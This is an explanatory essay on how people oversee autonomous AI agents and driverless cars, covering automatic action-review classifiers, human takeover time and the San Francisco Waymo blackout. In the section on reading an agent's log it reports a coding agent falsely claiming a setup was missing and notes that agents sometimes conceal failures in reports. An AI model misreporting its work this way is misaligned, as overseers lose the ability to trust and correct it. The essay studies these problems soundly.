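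Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than an owner would be, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the check that performed best. The catch rates also leave out false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%.

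Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the trial's because users chose their own mode and a model did the grading, but it comes from actual work.

### Automatic checks become the default

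On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier model reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then usually finds another way or asks the user, and after repeated blocks the user goes back to approving actions by hand. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow.

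According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. She gives only the ratio, but the change could greatly weaken the incentive to stand by. If an agent used to stop 12 times an hour, it would now stop about 1.3 times, just below the break-even point of 1.5 in the earlier example with a $60 hour and a $40 loss. A user running only that agent would have had good reason to stay before August, but would have slightly more reason to leave than to stay afterwards.

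Sandboxing, which limits what an agent can reach, has a similar effect. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that permission prompts fell by 84% when Claude Code could act without asking inside a sandbox.

Cursor, another maker of coding agents, has moved in the same direction. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe a classifier that reviews the small share of actions that existing rules and sandboxes don't cover. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and explains each block to the agent so the agent can try something safer. About 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The two figures don't give a before-and-after comparison, because the 40% is a share of actions in a few organisations and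 the 7% is a share of all chats.

Still, a developer whose chats followed Cursor's average would have about 14 chats for each one that interrupted them. Gomes and McPeak do not report how long the interrupting chat then waited for a response. Auto mode and Auto-review both replace a person with an automatic check. The published results cover how well that check performs, but not how well people handle the few requests that still reach them.

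### Agents that wait for people

The best-known figure on waiting is that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, a result from a study of Anthropic's own workforce that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. The study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), also found that by August 2026 interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. It drew on usage telemetry, calendars, surveys, internal messages and 17 interviews, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

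Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is the bottleneck. Managing agents, which they call "meta-work", grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites their estimate that an engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a 168-hour week. Hochstein also notes an engineer's complaint that agents raise trivial and urgent matters with equal concern. An overseer with ten requests waiting then can't easily tell which to answer first, and may miss a deadline even while working through the queue quickly.

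But the 80% figure could mean either that people were busy or that they were away. An engineer at the desk might run several agents, each of which works for two minutes and then waits eight minutes for its turn. Each agent then spends 80% of its time waiting. Another engineer might go home at 2.15 p.m. and leave one agent running. If it stops at 6 p.m. with a question and the engineer answers at 9 a.m. the next day, the agent has worked for 3.75 hours and waited for 15, so it has also spent 80% of its time waiting.

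These two engineers need different remedies, and the one who went home may need none if the answer could wait until morning. An agent may also have finished its task and be waiting for a new one, so no escalation is outstanding. Hochstein observes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and it may not matter for many of these waits.

The ratio of six to one is just as ambiguous. An employee who runs six agents through an eight-hour day produces 48 agent hours, but so does one who runs two agents around the clock. The first has more agents to oversee, while two-thirds of the second's agent hours fall outside working hours. Separating these cases would require sorting the waiting time by whether the employee was answering another agent, sitting in a meeting, or not working. Wilmers and colleagues may be able to do this because they have both telemetry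 and calendars.

An idle agent is not necessarily waiting for a person, either. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a 14.6-hour run in which coding agents built 11 features for a phone app, one after another. The model was working for only 26% of that time. Another Claude session approved the plans and managed the work, so the agents could continue without a human answer. The remaining time included tests, builds and gaps between messages. Counting all idle time as waiting for the overseer would have wrongly attributed the delay to that person.

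Figures on agents that run entirely unattended are scarce. Wallstreetcn notes that the six-to-one ratio leaves out fully autonomous agents, so total agent hours at Anthropic must be higher. Jellyfish Research puts the 99.9th percentile of Claude Code session length at 94 minutes, and found one run of over three hours in which the agent was mostly waiting for automated tests. Another agent was checking something every ten minutes and producing no output. None of these sources reports how often an unattended agent needed a person, or how long it took to get one.

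### The missing measurement

Nobody appears to have published data on deployed agents that link how often they escalate to how long people take to respond. Such data are what is most needed to test the weak form of the claim. Existing evidence shows that agents run longer and ask less, and separately that people are often slow or careless, but not that asking less makes people slower to answer.

The closest data come from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over about seven months, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and inline comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of reviews. Approval rates for human-written pull requests fell over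 the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload, with pull requests waiting longer and getting less attention once a reviewer reached them. They had no direct measure of code quality, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved. On that explanation, reviewers slowed down because they were busy with more reviews. The weak form predicts that people will also slow down when they have less to answer, which this study can't test.

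The SWE-chat logs may already contain the data to test this. They include more than 8,600 calls to the tool that agents use to ask the user a question. A researcher could measure how long each answer took, and whether answers took longer when the user had gone a long time without being asked anything. Baumann and colleagues' measure of session time excludes idle periods of more than two minutes, which makes sense for judging efficiency but discards the periods when the user may have been away.

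Anthropic could probably do better, because its change of default sharply reduced interruptions from a known date. Comparing all requests before and after 14 August would be misleading, since the automatic check removed the easy ones. But Claude also asks users to choose between approaches or clarify vague instructions, and users still answer those questions under the new default. Slower answers to them after the change would be evidence for the weak form. The comparison would also have to track the number of agents per person, since users who started more agents in August might be slower because they were busy.

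## Estimating how well a person takes over after a quiet period

Without data on how quickly overseers answer rare requests from agents, anyone designing an oversight arrangement has to estimate the response time. Most of the relevant research is about people who took over from automation in aircraft, power plants and cars. These people were nearly always at the controls already, so the findings mostly concern the effects of being unprepared rather than of being away.

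### What the overseer has to regain

Taking over well depends on situation awareness, the person's grasp of what is going on. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses human factors researcher Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant parts of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next.

The engineer who gets a message at 2 a.m. reaches the first level by reading that the agent has stopped at 3,000 old records. The engineer reaches the second level by understanding that no other copy exists and that the accounts department still needs the records, and the third by predicting that the shop will run on the old database for another day if nobody answers by five. The decision depends mostly on the second and third levels.

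People can lose this awareness while sitting in front of the system. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes three roles that take people out of the loop. A supervisor oversees a computer that controls the process, a monitor waits for a critical event, and a "passive information processor" follows what another controller does and accepts or rejects it. An engineer who approves an agent's commands has the third role. Kaber and Endsley argue that people in these roles often do badly when they have to intervene, because they haven't been planning and choosing actions themselves.

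One of their examples is a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot corrected for this with the rudder, so the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft fell thousands of feet, and the crew regained control seconds before it would have hit the ocean. A coding agent that works around one small error after another could likewise hand over a job in a much worse state than its overseer expects.

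Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human expertise, and then making it fail. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active to passive processing. If so, keeping the agent's window open isn't enough for an overseer, because watching is passive too.

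### The lumberjack effect

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the more general claim that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but worsens performance when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation rises as a machine does more of the work of gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

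Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that they published in 2014. Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by automation and by outcome, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the outcome always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
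|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The correlations measure how consistent the effects were, not how large, so a designer can't convert −0.34 into extra minutes of takeover time. Awareness fell with automation in five experiments, was unaffected in four and rose in two.

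Six of the experiments compared automation that only interprets information with automation that also helps choose what to do. Among these, more automation correlated with worse performance after a failure (−0.90), but only two of the six measured that performance, so the figure is unreliable. If it holds, it would be bad news for overseers of AI agents, which both choose actions and carry them out. Another limitation is that most of the 18 experiments used students, who had little practice at the task and no professional stake in it.

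### The dispute over control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same effect among professionals. Eight licensed crews worked in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, using a computerised procedure system at four degrees of automation. In each scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to contain the problem. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the fault, and their situation awareness went up.

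Wickens and colleagues raised five objections. The most basic is that the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation, but here the valve failed. A support system that still works might well help people deal with a broken valve.

But this objection makes the experiment more relevant to an agent's overseer. The stuck valve kept the automated procedure from going on to its next step, so people had to solve the problem. An agent that escalates is usually in the same position. The agent at the online shop still works, but it has found records that it is not allowed to delete. A total breakdown, as in most of the earlier experiments, is more like an agent crashing halfway through the job.

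The objection about situation awareness is stronger. Jamieson and Skraaning measured it after each scenario by asking operators how important various plant readings had been. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. An engineer may similarly know that backups are important but not whether the agent has made one. The reported rise in awareness therefore doesn't show that the crews understood the plant's current state better.

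The crews also said they felt more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues think this deserved more weight. The feeling might reflect a real problem that the performance measures missed, or unfamiliarity with a new system.

Another objection was that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) with a larger analysis that added two scenarios and again found no effect on response time or task performance. The last objection was that the experiment didn't measure routine performance. This prevents a full test of the trade-off, but it matters less here because a designer needs only performance during failures to estimate how well a person takes over.

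The experiment is good evidence that a high degree of automation does not necessarily impair a takeover by a trained crew on duty. It provides little evidence about surprise, since each crew met a stuck valve in all four scenarios and may have expected one after the first. An engineer who works alone and hears from an agent once a week lacks both the crew and the recent practice.

### How quiet the experiments were

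Endsley has also proposed a rule, the automation conundrum, that covers long quiet periods directly. As she restates it in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to have the information they need and be able to take over. "More automation" includes automation that runs for longer and handles longer sequences of tasks.

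That is close to the weak form of the claim about autonomy, but most of the experiments behind it did not vary how long the automation had been running. The 2014 meta-analysis compared degrees of automation. In Kaber and Endsley's own laboratory experiment, the quiet periods were short. Thirty students had to remove coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre, with ten ways of dividing the work between person and computer. In the trials that simulated failure, the students had to take over three times in ten minutes, for a minute each time. That left seven minutes of automation per trial, so the stretches before or between takeovers averaged at most a few minutes, and none could exceed seven.

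The coding agent at the online shop ran for seven hours before it stopped. These experiments don't show whether a person loses sixty times as much awareness in seven hours as in seven minutes, or loses most of it in the first ten minutes and little afterwards. If most of the loss comes early, lowering the escalation rate from one request an hour to one a day leaves the person only slightly less prepared, but if the loss builds up steadily, the same change could leave them much less prepared.

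People often handle the first failure of an automated system badly and then improve, because they have learned to expect failures. Most experiments include several failures in a session, so their averages mix the first with the rest. Performance on the first failure is usually a better guide than the average to how a person will handle a rare escalation.

When an agent escalates, the overseer doesn't have to spot a silent fault, as the pilot of the 747 did, but the agent must first have recognised the problem. Kaber and Endsley describe an airliner that took off from Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats in the wrong position. The automatic warning had failed, the crew had not checked for themselves, and the crash killed all but one of the people on board. An overseer who looks at an agent's work only when the agent asks is relying on it as that crew relied on the warning.

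### Rare requests that deserve refusal

Even when every request arrives, the overseer has to notice which ones to refuse. People searching for targets generally miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Part of this is inattention, but part can be a reasonable response to the odds.

Suppose 80% of dangerous requests touch a backup folder, but only 10% of safe ones do. If half of all requests are dangerous, a request that touches the folder has an 89% chance of being dangerous. If only one request in a hundred is dangerous, the chance is 7%. An overseer who approves every request that touches the folder will then be right 93% of the time, and will gradually learn to treat such requests as false alarms.

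Whether that is a good policy depends on how much harm each mistake does. If refusing a safe request wastes five minutes and approving a dangerous one destroys the only copy of the records, a 7% chance of danger is enough to justify refusing. But the overseer experiences the wasted five minutes much more often than the lost records. This is another reason to estimate accuracy separately for requests that deserve refusal, and to include them in the test only as often as they occur in real work. A test in which half the requests are dangerous will make overseers look more careful than they are at work.

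A lower escalation rate doesn't necessarily make this worse. If an automatic check handles the safe requests and passes the doubtful ones to a person, dangerous requests become rarer per day but make up a larger share of those the person sees. An overseer who gets two requests a week, one of them dangerous, has good reason to read both.

### Seconds at the wheel

Drivers can respond very quickly to a request to take over. Earlier in the trip that ended in the Tempe crash, the operator took manual control three seconds after an alert, although she often wasn't watching the road. Such a fast response doesn't necessarily mean that people can regain awareness of the situation in a few seconds.

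But a driver can put their hands on the wheel before finding out whether there is a car in the next lane. Doing so quickly may be enough if the right response is to brake gently and stay in lane. A driver who needs to swerve has to look first, so the time until the hands move leaves out most of the takeover. Takeover time, as defined here, runs until the first *effective* action.

How well a driver takes over also depends on what they were doing beforehand. The 2014 review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* compares cars that control only their speed and distance with cars that also steer. With either kind of automation, drivers who turn to other tasks have worse situation awareness than in manual driving. Highly automated cars give drivers more opportunity for other tasks because they no longer have to watch the road.

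How often drivers use that opportunity is less clear. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed, with only some studies showing a marked increase in glances away from the road. So the designer can't assume that every driver, or every overseer, uses freed attention for something else, and has to find out what the people in question do with it.

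Drivers are not reliable judges of their own situation awareness. Endsley cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Both could be true, since a driver may see more at some moments and less at others. But Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their own awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. An overseer's claim to know what the agent is doing is therefore very little evidence that they do.

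Takeover times from driving research don't apply to an agent's request for a decision, because a driver can see most of the relevant situation through the windscreen and an engineer can't see it on a phone. Some of the same factors probably do apply, so people will take longer if they were absorbed in something else or had only been watching.

### Reading what an agent has done

With most agents, the overseer has to read to regain context. Suppose the agent's log from its seven-hour run contains 20,000 words. At 250 words a minute, the engineer would need 80 minutes to read it all, nearly half of the three hours before the deadline. The parts about the old records might take only ten minutes to read, but the engineer would first have to find them.

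The agent's summary of the problem can save time, but it may be wrong. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, although its earlier search had found the right one. The agent later reported that the setup for authenticated access to npm, a tool for installing software packages, was missing, but it had already inspected a file that contained it.

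The false report is harder to notice than the failed read because it looks like any other statement of fact and produces no error. If the agent had then escalated to ask permission to create new login details, an overseer who trusted the report could have approved in seconds. An overseer who opened the file would have taken longer and given a better answer. A short takeover time is therefore desirable only if the overseer has had time to check what the decision depends on.

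Developers often don't check an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues cite work in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are often sensible, but they fail when the work has diverged from the plan, which is also when an agent is likely to be in trouble. Agents also sometimes write reports that conceal their failures.

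A designer also cannot assume that a clearer display will solve the problem. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found benefits from making automation more transparent when it controlled individual plant components. They failed to replicate those benefits for automation that carried out procedures, which is closer to what an agent does. A status page for an agent may still help, but any estimate of the time it saves should be based on measurement.

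*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a human in the loop is no meaningful control if the person gets the wrong evidence or arrives after the change that matters. Avoiding the first failure can cause the second, because an overseer who spends too long collecting better evidence arrives late. For the old records, the engineer has time for an hour of checking. If the deadline were ten minutes, careful checking would help only if somebody had prepared the evidence beforehand.

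### Skills that fade

Context and skill are easy to confuse because losing either makes a person slow. An engineer can regain context by reading, but the three hours between 2 and 5 a.m. are not enough to relearn how to move a database. An engineer can lose track of a job in a single night, while skill declines over months or years in which the agent does all the work.

Bainbridge warned that unused skills fade, and Endsley reports that researchers have since found skill loss in both aviation and vehicle automation. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people who learn a job with AI may never develop the expertise they would need to step in. Even experts rely on AI too much just outside their own field, for example when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Such a person can answer quickly and confidently, so measuring response times alone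 will not reveal the lack of expertise.

Skill loss therefore mainly lowers the second factor of availability, the chance that a timely answer is right. It may also lengthen decision time, because an unsure overseer has to look things up or ask a colleague. A designer can get a rough warning by asking when the overseer last did the same kind of task without the agent. If the answer is "two years ago" or "never", data from when the overseer was still in practice probably overestimates how well they would take over now.

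### Building an estimate

A designer can estimate takeover time for a particular system from its three parts: the time the person takes to notice the escalation, to regain context, and to decide. Each part needs a range of values, not just an average.

The designer can read notice time directly from the log, but should use entries from the hours when the agent is likely to escalate, because daytime entries don't show how long a request waits at 2 a.m.

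Context time is harder to measure because the log combines it with decision time. The designer can sort the combined times by how long it had been since the overseer last worked on the job. If requests take five minutes after an hour of silence and 25 minutes after a day, the designer should use 25 minutes for an overnight agent. The designer should also leave out answers that turned out to be careless, because including them would make the estimate of context time too low.

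To separate context time from decision time, the designer can run a few trial requests and ask the overseer three questions that match the levels of situation awareness: what has stopped, why it matters, and what will happen if nobody answers. Context time ends when the overseer can answer all three correctly. Decision time runs from then until they send a sound answer, including any wait for a colleague. People judge their own awareness too poorly for the designer to use the quicker method of asking whether they feel ready.

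Here is an invented estimate for the engineer at the online shop, who has 180 minutes:

| Part | Usual time | Slow time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10 min, on two nights in three | 300 min, on one night in three | 107 min |
| Context | 20 min, nine times in ten | 200 min, one time in ten | 38 min |
| Decision | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |

The engineer meets the deadline only when notice and context both take their usual time, for a total of 40 minutes. If the two are independent, the chance of that is 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6, so the answer is late on 40% of nights. Comparing the average with the deadline hides this risk. The averages add up to 155 minutes, which is 25 minutes under the deadline, but no actual night takes 155 minutes.

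The times for each part of the response may not be independent, since someone who is exhausted may be slow both to wake and to work out what has happened. If the log records all the times for each request, it is better to total them for each request and count how many totals fall within the deadline, because this preserves any correlation between the parts.

On the same figures, eliminating the cases where the engineer is slow to gather context would raise the chance of a timely answer only from 0.6 to 0.67, because the engineer would still be asleep one night in three. A colleague on night duty who noticed 95% of requests within ten minutes would raise it to about 0.86, even if they usually needed an hour for context instead of 20 minutes. With a one-hour deadline, however, the colleague would always be late, since their usual total is 80 minutes, while the engineer would still answer in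 time on six nights in ten.

Rare requests leave a designer with little data. If an overseer has answered ten out of ten in time, the true share of late answers could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Fifty out of fifty would lower that limit to about 6%, but an agent that escalates once a week takes nearly a year to send 50 requests. Until then, the designer can use response times from more frequent requests, but should treat them as a lower limit if the overseer had been following those jobs more closely.

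## What remote support of driverless cars shows

The overseer of a single coding agent may get fifty requests a year. A company with thousands of driverless cars gets requests much more often, and pays people to wait for them. Such companies show how quickly a team on duty can answer, and what happens when many cars need an answer at once.

### Advice and control

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates a vehicle from somewhere else. In remote assistance, the vehicle keeps driving itself and a person only gives it information or advice. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a remote assistance specialist can suggest how one of Aurora's driverless trucks should handle an unusual road closure, but can't drive the truck. The truck follows the suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so.

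Remote drivers and remote assistants have very different deadlines. A driver must react to the road almost immediately. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a 2019 study suggesting that a network delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. An assistant has as long as the car can wait where it is, which may be an hour in a parking space but much less in the middle of an intersection.

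Markey, a US senator, wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how they use remote staff. Most said that their staff only advise:

| Company | Can remote staff move the vehicle directly? | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
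| Waymo | Only to prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo said in February that it had never used its 2 mph tool outside training.

### From the car's doubt to the answer

Motional's letter to Markey describes a typical request. A car in a pick-up area meets traffic controls it doesn't recognise. It stops safely and sends the assistance centre a description of the situation with a proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if the way is clear. If the assistant can't resolve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send someone to it.

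Remote assistants at Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, work from a common pool instead of watching particular cars. According to Waymo's letter, software matches each request to a free assistant with the right certification, who returns to the pool after answering. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The average time from request to answer, including network delay and the assistant's review, is "a matter of seconds". Waymo also says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests by itself before anyone answers.

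This arrangement nearly eliminates notice time on an ordinary day, because someone is already waiting at a screen. But the assistant has seen nothing of the trip before joining. In Cummings and Mitchell's aircraft simulation, lost situation awareness caused more delay than queueing, which suggests that catching up should be slow. The companies shorten this step by asking narrow questions and showing the assistant what matters. Zoox's tool, for example, shows what the car detects, including sounds, and its planned next move.

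A remote assistant, like a driver, can see most of what matters, but the engineer with the old records can't. An agent's designer can also keep a pool of staff on standby, but should not assume that they will answer as quickly as Waymo's.

The companies probably know how long assistants take to respond to a vehicle they haven't been watching. Motional measures how long its assistants take to connect to a request and how long they take to resolve it, and Waymo scores its assistants on correctness and handling time. Their letters don't give the results. If the companies published those figures, they would show how much of the response time is spent waiting for an assistant and how much is spent by the assistant working out what is going on.

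### Seventy people and three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures from any of the seven companies. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for about 43 cars. The number of cars on the road per assistant was lower, since some of the fleet would have been charging or parked. The 70 also include a senior team that handles collisions and deals with the police, so not all of them were free to answer routine questions.

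Waymo also reported over 400,000 rides and four million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each hour of an assistant's time covers about 34 rides and 340 miles. Whether seventy assistants are enough depends on how often the cars need an answer. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds. At one answer per ride, an assistant would be busy for 17 minutes of each hour. At four per ride, each assistant would have 68 minutes of work per hour, and the queue of requests would keep growing.

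An outsider can't tell which of these is closer to the truth. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles get help from remote staff. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. May Mobility argued that companies measure it in different ways, so publishing it could mislead people.

May Mobility has a point about comparing companies, since a car that requests confirmation whenever it is slightly uncertain may be safer than one that rarely does. But that doesn't justify withholding the figure from someone who wants to know whether one company has enough staff for its own cars. They would need to know how many requests reach a human, how long each one takes, and how much the total varies from hour to hour. Waymo breaks down its request rates by city and time of day to plan staffing, so it already has much of this information.

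Markey's office paid more attention to network delay, and criticised Waymo because signals take longer to reach its assistants in the Philippines. That would be a serious concern for remote driving, but for assistance an extra tenth of a second matters much less than the wait for someone to be free. A two-minute wait for an answer is 480 times as long as the 250-millisecond network delay Waymo reported for its overseas staff.

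In its letter, Waymo told Markey that better software had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, that it expected this to continue, and that staffing levels would change accordingly. Motional described similar progress with unusual stationary obstacles, which fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% by 2026. These shares don't show how far the total number of interactions fell, or whether the remaining requests are harder.

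### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a remote assistant for confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the fire. It also said that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests had created a backlog, and that the resulting delays had added to congestion.

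The company was slower to give details. At a regulator's conference in January, its representative declined to say how many cars had stalled or when, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
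| 12 p.m. | First dark signals detected; cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities are losing power |
| 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and tries to park or recall its cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars must have stopped more than once, though some news reports and officials have treated the number of stops as the number of cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. After more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

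The remaining stops still caused serious trouble. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The city also struggled to reach anyone at Waymo. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March that the city's emergency department had called the company's first-responder hotline 31 times, and that one staff member had spent 53 minutes on hold. A supervisor at the hearing compared that wait with a legal standard of 30 seconds. The department's head also said that problems with the cars had begun almost immediately, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's account of several hours without notable trouble.

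Waymo told Markey in a letter that a car that loses communication with its assistants can drive on and find a place to pull over. During the blackout, many cars apparently had a connection but got no answer. Waymo wrote in its filing that a car that has requested confirmation waits until an assistant handles the request. Being able to pull over after losing a connection therefore gave little protection when the queue for assistants was long. Aurora wrote in its letter that its trucks must be able to make a safe manoeuvre if a specialist fails to respond for any reason, which covers both lost connections and long queues.

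### Three diagnoses

Waymo concluded that its cars had been too cautious. The confirmation requests, introduced early in its deployment, had worked in smaller outages but did not suit a fleet of its current size. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. It also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about traffic lights without power, so staff can respond sooner.

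Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw this as a management failure. He told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, but that Waymo couldn't handle so many cars needing help at once. He said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began to have problems. Even by Waymo's own timeline, that would have been nearly an hour before it did. Waymo said at the March hearing that it waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

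Missy Cummings, who co-authored the aircraft simulation, told Insurance Journal (2025) that remote operations exist so that humans are there when the system doesn't respond as it should. She wants the federal government to regulate these operations and make sure that companies have backup staff for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman both think companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size, to show that they can cope with large-scale failures.

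These diagnoses are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. Waymo's change should work well in the next blackout, and it costs less than keeping more people on duty, but it does nothing for a surge whose cause nobody anticipated. Backup staff could help with many kinds of surge, but they would have little to do between surges and would need to stay in practice. Suspending the service early is useful even when nobody knows the cause, if the cars can leave the road without help.

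It is also unclear how much a staff shortage explains the delays. Soon after the blackout, Smith suggested other possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars may have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. Waymo may also have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a lack of staff alone. Some stalled cars were blocking others, so answering requests in the wrong order could have cleared a car to go while another was still in its way.

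Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) gives some support to the first possibility, reporting that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks. An event that makes many machines need help can easily damage the means of helping them too. The blackout that darkened the traffic signals also cut power to the places where Waymo would have parked its cars.

A rough calculation also suggests that staff numbers were not the whole problem. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, that would have been about 58 hours of work, which 70 people with no other work could finish in 50 minutes. But the assistants also served other cities, the requests were concentrated in the evening, and 30 seconds is a guess. Without data on when the requests arrived and how long each took to handle, nobody outside Waymo can say whether twice as many assistants would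 have prevented the jam.

### A surge grows with the fleet

On an ordinary day, a fleet can double in size without sending more requests if each car asks for help half as often. The company can then answer requests as quickly as before with the same staff.

In a blackout, every car in the area may request help for the same reason at about the same time. The number of requests then depends mainly on how many cars are there, and much less on how often they request help on other days. For example, if 829 cars each send one request at once and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, 70 assistants need about six minutes to clear the queue. With twice as many cars, they need about 12 minutes. Ordinary response times would not have shown the company that its surge capacity per car had halved.

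If a company staffs for the ordinary rate of requests, its staff therefore become less able to handle a surge as its cars become more autonomous. Waymo's statement to Markey suggests that it staffs roughly this way. Waymo also said that it can deploy more assistants when needed, but not how many or how quickly. At the March hearing, it declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars in operation or to say when it would increase its capacity.

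The surge needn't involve the whole fleet. Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles in several cities in December 2025, so the 829 in the blackout were at most a third. If many cities share a pool of remote staff, those who are free can help the city in trouble. This works well for local events such as a power cut, but not for a software fault that affects every city at once.

Zoox monitors in real time how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. Reducing the number of cars limits how many can need help next, but it does little for those already stuck in an intersection.

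Regulators could also set a minimum standard for response times. The California commission asked companies about one for the staff who talk to passengers. Waymo opposed it, arguing that staffing levels and response times may vary as fleets grow and as cars handle more problems without people. That argument may be reasonable for average staffing, but without a standard, the company decides how long passengers wait during a surge. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance.

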